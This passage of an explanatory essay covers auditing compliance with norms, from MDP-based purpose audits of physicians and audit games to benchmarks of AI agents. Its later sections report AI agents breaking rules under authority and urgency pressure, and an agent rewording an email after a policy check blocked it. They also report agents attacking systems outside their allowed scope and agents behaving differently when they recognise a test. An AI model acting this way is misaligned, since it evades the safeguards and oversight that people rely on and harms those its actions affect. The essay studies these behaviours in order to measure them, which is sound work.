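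If we take the treatment rewards and set $\Phi(s_5) = 10$, with zero for the other states, sending the record from s4 earns $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$, and the diagnosis that follows a successful test earns 2 instead of 12. Waiting in s5 costs 1 per step. The total value of sending from s4 is $7.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 8.64$, the same as before. A physician with these rewards cares mostly about sending the record, but acts in every state like one who cares only about the diagnosis.

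Two motives that led to the same action can lead to different actions when circumstances change. Suppose the test equipment breaks and the success rate falls to zero. A physician who wants the diagnosis no longer has a reason to send records from s4, but one who gets 7.2 from sending them continues as before. An auditor interested in motive should therefore look for past changes of this kind, such as a month when the test was unavailable or the sale of the physician's share of the practice. If he referred patients at the same rate after the sale, the fee was probably not the reason.

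### People who plan imperfectly

AUDIT also assumes that the auditee finds the best strategy. This standard is too strict for people because, as Tschantz and colleagues point out, MDPs are useful for automated planning but are not specialised models of how people plan. The standard is not a problem when a hospital uses the model to write a procedure in advance, but a physician often has only a few minutes between patients to decide.

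A conscientious physician who picks the best action 95 per cent of the time will make 20 decisions in a row without a mistake in only 36 per cent of cases ($0.95^{20}$). AUDIT would report a mismatch in the other 64 per cent, and under an exclusivity rule each of those cases would count as a violation.

Tschantz and colleagues hope to replace optimal planning with a better model of human planning, but they quote a handbook's verdict that no comprehensive theory of bounded rationality exists. A common stopgap is a model of noisy choice, in which people usually take the better action and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

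$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures precision. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the model approaches the perfect planner that AUDIT assumes.

Suppose one physician cares only about treatment, while another gives equal weight to the diagnosis and the fee. Each has a clear X-ray and can either make the diagnosis or send the record first. Sending is worse than diagnosing by 1.2 for the first physician but better by 7.8 for the second, who is therefore almost certain to send the record.

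| Precision $\lambda$ | Chance that the treatment-only physician sends from s2 | How much more likely a referral is with the fee motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4 times |
| 2 | 8% | 12 times |
| 5 | 0.2% | 400 times |

The auditor can now treat the referral as evidence of a certain strength rather than as proof. If the auditor thinks that 10 per cent of physicians in this position act partly for the fee, and $\lambda$ is 2, one referral from s2 raises the probability that this physician does so to 57 per cent. A second, independent one raises it to 94 per cent. Deniability is tenable when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is for a referral from s4. Physicians would make that referral whether or not they were acting partly for the fee, so it leaves the probability almost unchanged.

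The table also shows how much depends on $\lambda$, which the auditor has to estimate from people without the suspected motive. If colleagues with no stake in the practice send 8 per cent of records with clear X-rays, $\lambda$ is about 2. The size of the rewards also matters here, though it wouldn't for a perfect planner. Doubling the reward of 12 for a diagnosis doubles the gap at s2, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

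The auditor should model the alternative motive as carefully as the innocent one. With $\lambda = 2$, a physician who wants the fee would diagnose a clear X-ray immediately only once in about 6 million cases, so a single immediate diagnosis would almost clear the suspect. But a real physician who wants the fee might occasionally diagnose immediately so that nobody notices a pattern. The auditor should therefore allow for fee motives of different strengths, including weak ones.

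Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used an MDP in a similar way to infer which goal a person is pursuing. Tschantz and colleagues point out that such methods can give some probability to a goal even when the person's actions are inconsistent with pursuing it under their strict definition. An auditor who uses these methods can allow for honest mistakes but can no longer prove that an act was not for treatment. The auditor also still cannot detect the transformation with $\Phi$, because it preserves every gap in value and therefore the pattern of mistakes.

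### What it takes to deter

An auditor who treats pay as a guide to wants can ask a different question, which is whether the sanctions make violations unprofitable. Suppose the physician cares for profit alone and a referral from s2 earns 9. The hospital detects it with probability $D$ and imposes a penalty $\rho$ after $k$ steps. The penalty deters him only if

$$\gamma^k D \rho > 9$$

With a detection probability of 0.05, a delay of one step and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty has to exceed $9/(0.9 \times 0.05) = 200$, more than 22 times the fee of 9. If the fee stands for $900, the penalty has to exceed $20,000.

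| Detection probability | Delay in steps | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 637 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

A hospital that can't impose penalties above 50 would have to detect at least one referral in five.

The result depends heavily on what the physician is assumed to want. If he values treatment and money equally, he gains only 7.8 by sending, and the threshold falls to about 173. If he values treatment more than 7.5 times as much as money, he needs no deterrent. Most hospitals presumably employ more physicians of this kind than purely greedy ones, which would explain why they manage with penalties far below 200.

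None of this changes what the norm requires. A referral from s2 violates the norm whether the penalty is 4 or 400, and it is still a violation when the physician has correctly calculated that referring brings a higher reward.

### The cost of watching

Detection costs money, so the institution has incentives too. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement in stochastic environments*, simulated this with selfish agents that travel along lanes divided into cells. The agents enter and leave through gateways and move one cell at a time, and each move succeeds with probability 0.99. Each agent knows only its own position, so agents can get in one another's way.

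Eight norms, one per lane, prescribe the direction of travel. If the enforcer detects an agent going the wrong way, it turns the agent round and penalises it. The agents know how likely detection is and break the norm when they expect to gain from it. With $\mu$ agents and a detection probability $D$, monitoring reduces the enforcer's reward by $1.1^{10\mu D} \times 10^{-3}$ per time step, an amount that grows exponentially with $D$. Each sanction reduces the reward by another 0.05.

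With ten agents, penalties covered the cost of enforcement up to a detection probability of about 0.09, and the enforcer's profit was highest at 0.03. Fagundes and colleagues warn that many coordination problems may remain at such a low probability, because selfish agents then have little reason to keep to the right direction. Since an enforcer funded by fines needs violations to make money, its profit does not measure compliance.

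The short paper doesn't report how many violations occurred at each level, the figure a designer of norms would most want. It also gives the penalty as 0.1 in the text but 1.0 in the formal norm. After the cost of the sanction, the enforcer keeps 0.05 per detected violation with the first value and 0.95 with the second. The exact break-even point therefore deserves little weight, but the conflict between revenue and compliance doesn't depend on it.

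### Audits as games

In the lane simulation, the detection probability is the same everywhere, but a real auditor chooses where to look, and auditees adapt. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as an employee who wants to look at a record without permission. The hospital divides its inspections among the possible targets and sets a rate of punishment, and then the employee picks a target.

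Suppose a hospital employee values reading a celebrity's record at 8 and a neighbour's at 2. The hospital can inspect one of the two records each day, and the fine is 10. If it always inspects the celebrity's record, the employee reads the neighbour's and gains 2. If it chooses at random each day, with an 80 per cent chance of inspecting the celebrity's record and a 20 per cent chance of inspecting the neighbour's, the expected fine for reading either record equals the gain, and any higher fine deters him from reading either.

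Doubling the fine to 20 would halve the inspections that the hospital needs. But high fines can also make the hospital an unpleasant place to work and reduce productivity, so Blocki and colleagues count punishment itself as a loss, which limits how large the fine should be.

They look for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the hospital commits to its inspection plan and the employee then chooses his best response. Commitment helps because an auditor who can change plans is tempted to stop inspecting once nobody is snooping, and the employees know this. Datta (2014), in *Privacy through Accountability*, adds that the plan should still work when everyone knows it, as a good cipher does. The employee may know that the hospital inspects the celebrity's record on 80 per cent of days, as long as he can't tell which days.

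Inspectors also differ in what they can inspect. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models a defender with $k$ inspection resources and a larger number $n$ of targets, where each resource can inspect only some of the targets. For example, a human auditor may lack the expertise to judge a radiology referral or the authority to open a psychiatric file.

Auditing many people at once creates a further difficulty, because each person's risk of being fined can depend on how many others cheat. Suppose 100 clerks can each gain 1 by cheating, the fine is 5, and the auditor sees every suspicious case but can investigate only ten. A clerk who cheats alone will certainly be fined and lose 4. If all 100 cheat, each has a one in ten chance of being fined and gains 0.5 on average. Universal honesty and universal cheating are therefore both stable, and the auditor can't choose which one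 occurs. To rule out universal cheating, the auditor would need to be able to investigate more than 20 cases or impose a fine above 10. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) addresses problems of this type by designing the audit to guarantee the auditor's result even in the worst equilibrium, where the agents may lie.

All these calculations depend on the auditees' gains, which the auditor rarely knows. Datta and his colleagues have also developed audit methods for "Byzantine" auditees, who may behave in any way. These methods assume nothing about what auditees want, but they can't exploit the fact that most people respond to penalties.

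### Whether incentives belong in the model

The case for keeping incentives out of an audit model is that the standard should not change to fit practice. An institution's pay may encourage exactly what the rules forbid. Two physicians who send the same record from s2 have broken the same rule, even if only one of them earns a fee. Including sanctions in the reward also makes a violation look reasonable if the fine is small enough.

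Incentives are worth modeling because a model of norms alone can't predict who will break the norms. An auditor who also has a profit model can compare the best strategy for treatment with the best strategy for pay and find the states where they differ. In the hospital, these are the cases with clear X-rays, so inspections are most useful there. The comparison can also expose a bad payment rule before anyone has acted on it.

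These arguments concern different tasks, and an auditor can accept both by using the same states, actions and transition probabilities with two reward functions. The auditor uses the purpose scores to reach a verdict and the estimates of what physicians want, taking pay and penalties into account, to decide where to look. The auditor has to keep these uses strictly separate, because knowing that a physician has a fee at stake may lead the auditor to interpret ambiguous X-rays as evidence against him. The auditor also needs to inspect some cases at random. Otherwise audits will find violations only among physicians with a fee at stake, and the next version of the model will be built on the conclusion that nobody else commits them.

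A well-known experiment exposed a weakness even in the predictive model. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from day care, so that a teacher had to stay after closing time. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper. Six introduced a fine and four served as controls. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced the fine for twelve, according to their 1998 draft.

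The number of late parents rose significantly. When the centres removed the fine, it did not fall again.

The deterrence calculation predicts the opposite. Suppose being late saves a parent time worth 5 but causes guilt worth 6, so she arrives on time. A fine of 3 should lower the value of lateness from −1 to −4. But if the parent now regards the extra time as a service she pays for, the guilt disappears and lateness is worth $5 - 3 = 2$. If the guilt doesn't return when the fine ends, lateness is worth 5. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise the explanation similarly, saying that the fine turned extra care into a commodity and crowded out the parents' social motives.

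Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise what parents may have inferred from the fine. The arrangement between parents and centres didn't specify what would happen to someone who was always late, so a parent who had feared losing her place might conclude from a small fine that nothing worse would follow. In an MDP, that conclusion would change her estimate of the transition probabilities, whereas a loss of guilt would change her rewards, and either change could explain the rise in lateness.

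Ten centres in one city are a small sample, and a higher fine or a better explanation to the parents might have had the usual deterrent effect. The study still refutes the assumption that an auditor can add a penalty to an existing reward function and change nothing else. Forecasting how people will respond to a new sanction requires data collected after it is introduced, preferably from a trial in part of the institution.

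Whether the late parents broke a norm also depends on what the centre meant by the fine. If the centre meant it as a price, a late parent who pays has done nothing wrong. If the centre still required punctuality, the parents were breaking the rule more often than before. The auditor can't tell which from the parents' behaviour and has to ask the centre.

### Telling a breach from its reasons

Some people break a norm for reasons that an institution should want to hear. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore separate the observation of a breach from the judgement of its type. They call an intentional violation disobedience and distinguish four types, apart from unintentional violations:

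| Type | Example | What the violator offers | Attitude to the sanction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | A driver doesn't know the speed limit | An excuse | Wants to avoid it | Usually milder, with better information |
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No justification | Hopes to escape it or finds it worth the gain | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
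| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A justification | Expects a waiver | Waiver |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote self-examination | An explanation of why the rule should change | Accepts it | Sanction, and a record for those who review the rule |
| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that the law doesn't matter to him | Nothing | Wants it | Sanction, and no part in the reform of the rule |

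The institution first establishes which norms applied and whether the agent broke one. It then examines the reasons offered, assigns the breach exactly one type, and responds. If it later changes the type, it records the change. A breach counts as direct disobedience unless someone proves that it is another type.

The design separates the norms from the enforcement policy, which determines the sanctions and the reasons that the institution accepts. The speeding taxi with the sick passenger has therefore broken the limit, and the breach is recorded even though nobody fines it. If the norms explicitly permitted the speeding, there would be no breach. Recording unpunished breaches also lets the auditor count them. If a hospital waives the sanction for 300 of every 1,000 unauthorised disclosures, either the rule needs a written exception or the waivers are too easy to get.

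Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent might decide whether to disobey without adding up all its wants into one reward. The agent compares options in pairs, scoring the reasons for and against each option separately. An option is acceptable if the support for it is at least as strong as the case against it. In their example, an activist compares posting the images openly with obeying the ban. Open protest scores 8 for and 3 against, so it is acceptable. Obeying scores 4 for and 5 against, so it is not. The scores are invented for illustration, and the agent would need a way to obtain them.

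The proposal is conceptual. Slavkovik and colleagues did not build a system, because they thought a toy version would teach them little more than the analysis did. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes and leave appeals for later work.

The method asks for reasons and checks them, so it avoids inferring motives from behaviour alone. But the minimum check is weak, because a justification has only to be relevant, consistent with the recorded account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A physician who referred a patient without need and wrote "X-ray unclear" would pass if the image had been lost. He could deny wrongdoing as easily as before, and he would also have a waiver.

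The deterrence calculation applies to one of these types, direct disobedience, in which the violator weighs the gain against the chance of a sanction. An activist who accepts the ban as part of the protest won't respond the same way to a higher chance of detection, and may welcome it. For the owner who speeds to show off, a larger fine makes the display more impressive. Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that trolling is a reason to reconsider the sanction and leave the norm as it is.

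## Auditing AI agents against explicit norms

Suppose the hospital hands its referrals to an AI agent. The agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) with tools for opening records, sending emails and running code. It reads each X-ray report, decides whether the patient needs the outside test, and sends the record if so. The norms are the same as for a physician, but the auditor can now run experiments that no physician would tolerate, and some of the earlier methods no longer work.

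### What changes for the auditor

An auditor can show the agent the same clear X-ray 1,000 times and count the referrals. The physician who sent a record from s4 had tenable deniability because his log contained no clear X-rays, but the auditor can create clear X-rays to test the agent. The auditor can also change one detail at a time. If the agent's instructions mention the referral fee, the auditor can delete that sentence, rerun the same cases and see whether the number of referrals falls.

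The state is a bigger problem than it was for the physician. A language model's next output depends on its context, which is all the text it is given, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. If the auditor defines the state as the whole context plus any files and databases the agent can change, the Markov property holds, but hardly any state occurs twice. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words) and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts. Even when the auditor recreates a state exactly, the agent may act differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. AUDIT's third check, which requires the same action whenever a state recurs, would count this as a mismatch.

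The auditor has to group contexts into a small number of states, such as "X-ray clear, no approval yet", and may leave out something that matters. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the AI assistant OpenClaw that instructed the agent to edit a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. Two runs with identical instructions can then differ because of something the agent wrote weeks ago, so the auditor has to save that file along with the log.

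The list of actions is open-ended too. If the hospital removes the email tool but the agent can still run code, the agent can send the record with a short script. The auditor should therefore define "disclose" by an effect, such as a patient's file leaving the hospital's network, not by tool names. An open-ended list also makes rules about purpose harder to check, because AUDIT compares each action with the best alternative. An auditor who thinks of a clearly better alternative can usually still show that an action was not optimal, but no auditor can show that an action was optimal when the alternatives are unlimited.

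### Records that can settle a rule

Full logging is useful only if the log contains the right fields. Nian and colleagues define an audit verdict as a tuple $(s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, where $s$ is the action, $c$ is the context in which it occurred, $\nu$ is the finding under a stated rule, $r$ is the responsible component, and $\sigma$ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record.

They consider only structural rules, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Applied to a record $\mathcal{L}$, a rule $\pi$ gives one of the results comply, violate or $\bot$ (undecidable). For a set of rules $\Pi$, the share that the record can decide is

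$$\text{SPDR} = \frac{|\{\pi \in \Pi : \pi(\mathcal{L}) \neq \bot\}|}{|\Pi|}$$

Suppose the hospital has 20 rules for its agent, and six of them depend on whether a radiologist approved the referral. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can use it to decide at most 14 of the rules, or 70 per cent. Adding that field could raise the number, but logging more events without it would not. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant step.

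Taken literally, this is too pessimistic. Suppose a rule allows a referral only if a radiologist approves it and the recipient is a licensed laboratory. If the log doesn't record whether the radiologist approved but shows that the record went to a newspaper, the agent violated the rule either way. The three-valued method of Garg and colleagues would find this violation, because one false condition is enough.

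The measure also counts every rule equally, so a developer can raise the score by adding trivial rules. By convention, a system with no rules scores 100 per cent. An auditor should report which rules are undecidable as well as how many. It helps to separate rules that lack a field from duties whose deadline hasn't passed, since waiting will settle only those duties.

A log can record an action accurately but omit context that changes its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email with a person's approval. The log omits that a policy check had blocked the agent's first email, and that the agent had then changed the text and tried again. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get around the check.

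Keeping such a record is feasible. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program by members of their group that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis signs its records and links them so that changing one entry invalidates the links after it. It typically delayed calls by 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of 6 per cent. The record shows which component made a call but not always the chain of people and agents that led to it.

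All the evidence comes from the group's own tools, and the group has not yet carried out a complete audit with the framework. The framework also excludes rules that require interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

### Compliance under pressure

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAC-Bench, which tests whether agents follow rules that get in the way of their task. One language model extracts 847 checkable rules from laws and security standards, such as the EU's data protection regulation. Another turns them into 4,128 scenarios and adds pressure, such as an urgent request from the chief executive. A third builds a simulated company with databases and file systems for the agent to work in. Each run uses newly generated details, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers.

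Each run gets a violation score, which is the share of the applicable rules that the agent broke, weighted by severity. The compliance rate $CR$ is one minus the average score, and the success rate $SR$ is the share of completed tasks. The "Machiavellian gap" compares how much each falls under pressure:

$$MG = \left|(CR_{\text{base}} - CR_{\text{adv}}) - (SR_{\text{base}} - SR_{\text{adv}})\right|$$

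A large gap is meant to identify agents that keep succeeding by breaking rules, but because the gap is an absolute value, it can be just as large for agents that fail because they follow the rules. An agent whose success falls by 60 points because it refuses to break any rule has a gap of 60, and so does an agent whose compliance falls by 60 points while it completes every task.

The published results avoid this problem by using a simpler figure, success minus compliance under pressure. The researchers justify this by saying that both rates are above 98 per cent without pressure, although their figures include baseline compliance rates as low as 94.1 per cent. The table shows four of the twelve models, all under combined pressure from authority and urgency.

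| Model | Success | Compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% | 39.3 |
| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% | 48.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% | 74.1 |

Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, but two of the findings matter for audits in general. First, authority alone lowered GPT-5's compliance from 99.1 to 40.2 per cent. An auditor who ignored who made the request when grouping contexts would merge two very different states. Second, the software around the model matters as much as the model. GPT-4o complied 72.1 per cent of the time as a single agent and 38.5 per cent in a system where a coordinator delegated work to several agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent attended only to its own part of the task. Whatever the reason, an auditor can't assume that a verdict on one set-up holds for another with the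 same model.

The benchmark also multiplies average success by average compliance to get a combined score. This score can mislead because the averages don't show whether the same runs did well on both. Suppose half of the runs succeed by breaking every rule, and the other half comply fully but fail. The combined score is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, though no run both succeeded and complied. An auditor should count the runs that did both.

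In MAC-Bench, either a program or a language model that reads the log (the judge) decides whether the agent broke a rule. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts came from each or how often the judge was right. The effect of the judge's errors depends on how common violations are. Suppose the judge misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases. If the true violation rate is 65 per cent, the measured rate is 60 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the measured rate is 6.7 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the flagged cases are actually compliant. Errors of this size therefore can't easily explain the sharp falls in compliance under pressure, but they make the ranking of models a few points apart less certain.

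### Rules for a trading agent

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, separate the two ways of checking. They gave five agents $10,000 each in simulated money to trade shares and cryptocurrencies at live market prices for 30 days, deciding every four hours. In one version of the test, the agents had to follow written rules. Hard rules limited borrowing, order size and the share of the account in any one asset. Lower-ranked preferences covered matters such as how much cash to hold.

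A program checked the trades. The most common hard violation was exceeding the limit of 15 per cent in a single asset, which GPT-5.4 did 31 times and Qwen3-Max 36 times per 100 decisions. The logs suggest that the agents mostly took the rule into account but miscalculated, for instance by failing to add a new order correctly to what they already held. They also sometimes treated the limit as a target, but a holding of exactly 15 per cent rises to about 16.3 per cent of the account if its price goes up by a tenth and nothing else changes.

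Profit did not indicate how well a model followed the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both earned about 5.7 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 satisfied all the hard rules in 88 per cent of its decisions, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Some of the preferences conflict. One discourages changing a position by more than 10 per cent of the account in a single round, and another discourages trades smaller than 10 per cent. Apart from a few exceptions, an agent building a 15 per cent position from nothing has to go against one of them, because a single trade would be too large and splitting it would make at least one trade too small. An auditor should look for such conflicts before using a set of rules to rank agents.

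Judge models scored the agents' explanations, according to whether they identified the rules that applied and handled conflicts correctly. Three judges scored the same decisions:

| Trading agent | Decisions that satisfied all hard rules (program) | Qwen3.5 as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.877 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.516 |
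| Grok-4.20 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.699 | 0.652 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.613 | 0.511 | 0.545 | 0.428 |

The average rank correlation between pairs of judges was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only five agents to rank, and two random rankings of five would agree at least as well as the least similar pair of judges about 12 per cent of the time. The judges also received the program's findings as the correct answer, which gave them a common starting point. An auditor usually needs a verdict on a particular decision, whereas the correlation concerns overall averages. If a hospital required a score of 0.7, Gemini-3.1-Pro would pass with two judges and fail with the third.

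The violation counts are more reliable because a program computed them from the trades. But a live market can't be rerun, so the benchmark lacks one of the main advantages of auditing software. Each agent produced a single history, in which one bad purchase can affect many later decisions, so 100 decisions in one history provide less information than 100 separate runs.

An auditor can misjudge an agent even from an exact log of its trades if the environment is faulty. In another part of the test, an agent using Gemini-3.1-Pro made a trade, but its account was slow to update and showed no change when the agent checked. The agent treated the order as delayed and repeated it several times. An auditor who saw only the repeated orders might have called them reckless. Zhao and colleagues discarded the run.

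### Norms that nobody tells the agent

Agents may also have to follow norms that are not in their instructions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether a newcomer can work out such a norm from how others behave and what happens to those who break it. The newcomer moves around a simulated place, such as a café, to complete small tasks among 5 to 9 other agents. The 50 possible norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't know them already. For example, one type forbids using a certain door, and another requires a queue with a particular bend.

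The model is a decision process in which the newcomer sees everything except the norm. If $\omega$ is 1 when the newcomer breaks the norm and 0 otherwise, its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\omega$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty. Violations remain possible, so this is enforcement and not regimentation. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, during which a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. It then has to complete new tasks without any further learning.

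A program decides whether each move breaks the norm, so the main results don't depend on a judge. Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of runs in a familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, this rose to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. An auditor can use the same comparison elsewhere, because if an agent stops breaking a rule once the rule is in its instructions, the earlier violations were probably unintentional.

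Li and colleagues used a judge model for the separate question of whether the newcomer described the norm correctly. Thirty people reviewed 300 of the judge's decisions and rated their agreement at a median of 4 out of 5, so these results are somewhat less certain. They suggest that the models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while others made 173 moves that contradicted it and went unpenalised, and dropped it only after being penalised itself. Since every violation in NormGym brings a visible penalty, one of those moves should have been enough to show that the belief was wrong. A few public sanctions may therefore not be enough to teach an institution's agents the rules.

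Penalties can also keep an agent from completing its goals. In NormGym, an ordinary reinforcement-learning program completed 10.7 per cent of its goals when it was penalised for violations and collisions, and 100 per cent when the researchers removed those penalties.

### A Markov chain from the agent's runs

With enough runs, an auditor can estimate how likely the agent is to break a norm from each situation it gets into. The usual tool is a Markov chain, which is what remains of an MDP once the strategy is fixed. Suppose the hospital's agent may send a record only with a radiologist's approval, and the auditor has logs of 1,000 simulated runs. The auditor sorts the contexts into a few states, counts the moves between them and divides to get probabilities:

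| From | To | Runs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record open | Approval requested | 900 | 0.90 |
| Record open | Closed without sending | 80 | 0.08 |
| Record open | Sent without approval | 20 | 0.02 |
| Approval requested | Approved and sent | 810 | 0.90 |
| Approval requested | Refused | 90 | 0.10 |
| Refused | Closed without sending | 72 | 0.80 |
| Refused | Sent without approval | 18 | 0.20 |

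The probability of a violation is then

$$0.02 + 0.90 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.038$$

This equals the share of runs that contained a violation, 38 in 1,000. A chain fitted to complete runs from the same starting state always reproduces the violation rate in those runs, so the agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

An auditor can use the chain to answer questions that a simple count can't. If a stricter hospital refuses 40 per cent of requests, the predicted violation rate rises to 9.2 per cent. Requiring a person's confirmation after each refusal would interrupt only 9 per cent of runs but could prevent 18 of the 38 violations. The estimated 0.20 probability of a violation after a refusal comes from only 90 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 13 to 29 per cent. To narrow this interval, the auditor can start another 1,000 runs from just after a refusal instead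 of waiting for refusals to occur.

All of this assumes that nothing before the refusal affects what the agent does next. Suppose 45 of the 90 refusals followed an urgent request, and 17 of the 18 violations were among them. The violation rate after a refusal is then 38 per cent for urgent requests and 2 per cent for the rest, compared with an average of 20 per cent. If every request were urgent and the other probabilities stayed the same, the overall rate would be 5.4 per cent. An auditor can check for this by splitting the runs by what happened earlier and comparing the rates. If they differ, the state needs to include the earlier event.

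The prediction for the stricter hospital also assumes that the agent would behave the same way if refusals were more common. An agent with a memory might instead stop asking. Recording which moves are the agent's and which are the hospital's lets the auditor treat the model as an MDP and test a change on one side by itself.

The auditor should also check the chain on runs that were not used to fit it. With a violation rate of 3.8 per cent, 300 new runs should contain about 11 violations, but anything from 5 to 18 would be unsurprising, so this check detects only large errors. After an update to the language model, the auditor has to collect new runs, because the old probabilities describe a different strategy.

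### Out-of-scope actions and recognised tests

Some norms limit which systems an agent may access. Suppose an auditor gives two agents 50 simulated security tasks each and a list of systems they may attack. The first agent breaks into an unlisted system in 15 tasks, and the second in 3. If the auditor switched off a safeguard for the test, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, these results don't show how often the agents would break into unlisted systems with the safeguard on.

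The counts include only successful attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. A less capable model might try just as often and fail. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent respects its scope should count attempts too.

The agents' violation rates are 30 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 19 to 44 per cent) and 6 per cent (about 2 to 16 per cent). The difference between the agents is fairly clear, but either agent's true rate could be well above or below the estimate.

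More runs would narrow these intervals, but they would not help if the agent recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent recognises the test, $v_1$ its violation rate when it does, and $v_0$ its rate when it doesn't. The auditor measures

$$v = (1-\rho)\,v_0 + \rho\,v_1$$

but wants to know $v_0$, the rate to expect in real use. If the agent never breaks a rule in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 90 per cent of them, a true rate of 10 per cent looks like 1 per cent. After 3,000 clean runs, the usual upper bound on the measured rate is 0.1 per cent, but $v_0$ could still be 1 per cent. If the agent recognises 99 per cent of tests, $v_0$ could be 10 per cent.

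A simulation can also overstate how often an agent breaks rules, because an agent that recognises the simulation may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone and break rules it would otherwise respect. A high rate of violations in a simulation is still a reason for concern, since the agent could mistake a real system for a simulation.

MAC-Bench is designed to make its simulated companies hard to recognise as simulations. Its databases take a realistic 50 to 300 milliseconds to respond, and other software returns standard error codes. However, MAC-Bench doesn't measure whether agents notice the simulation. An auditor could do so by mixing test cases with real cases replayed in a sealed copy of the system, and asking the agent to tell them apart. If the agent does better than chance, recognition could be distorting the results. A score no better than chance could mean either that the agent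 can't tell them apart or that it is hiding its ability to do so.

A more direct check is to vary how artificial a test looks while keeping the norm and the task the same. If the violation rate rises as the hospital's simulated patients become more realistic, the earlier tests were probably too easy to recognise. The auditor can also compare the violation rate in tests with the rate in the agent's real logs, if the cases are similar and the logs contain the fields needed to tell whether the agent broke the rule.
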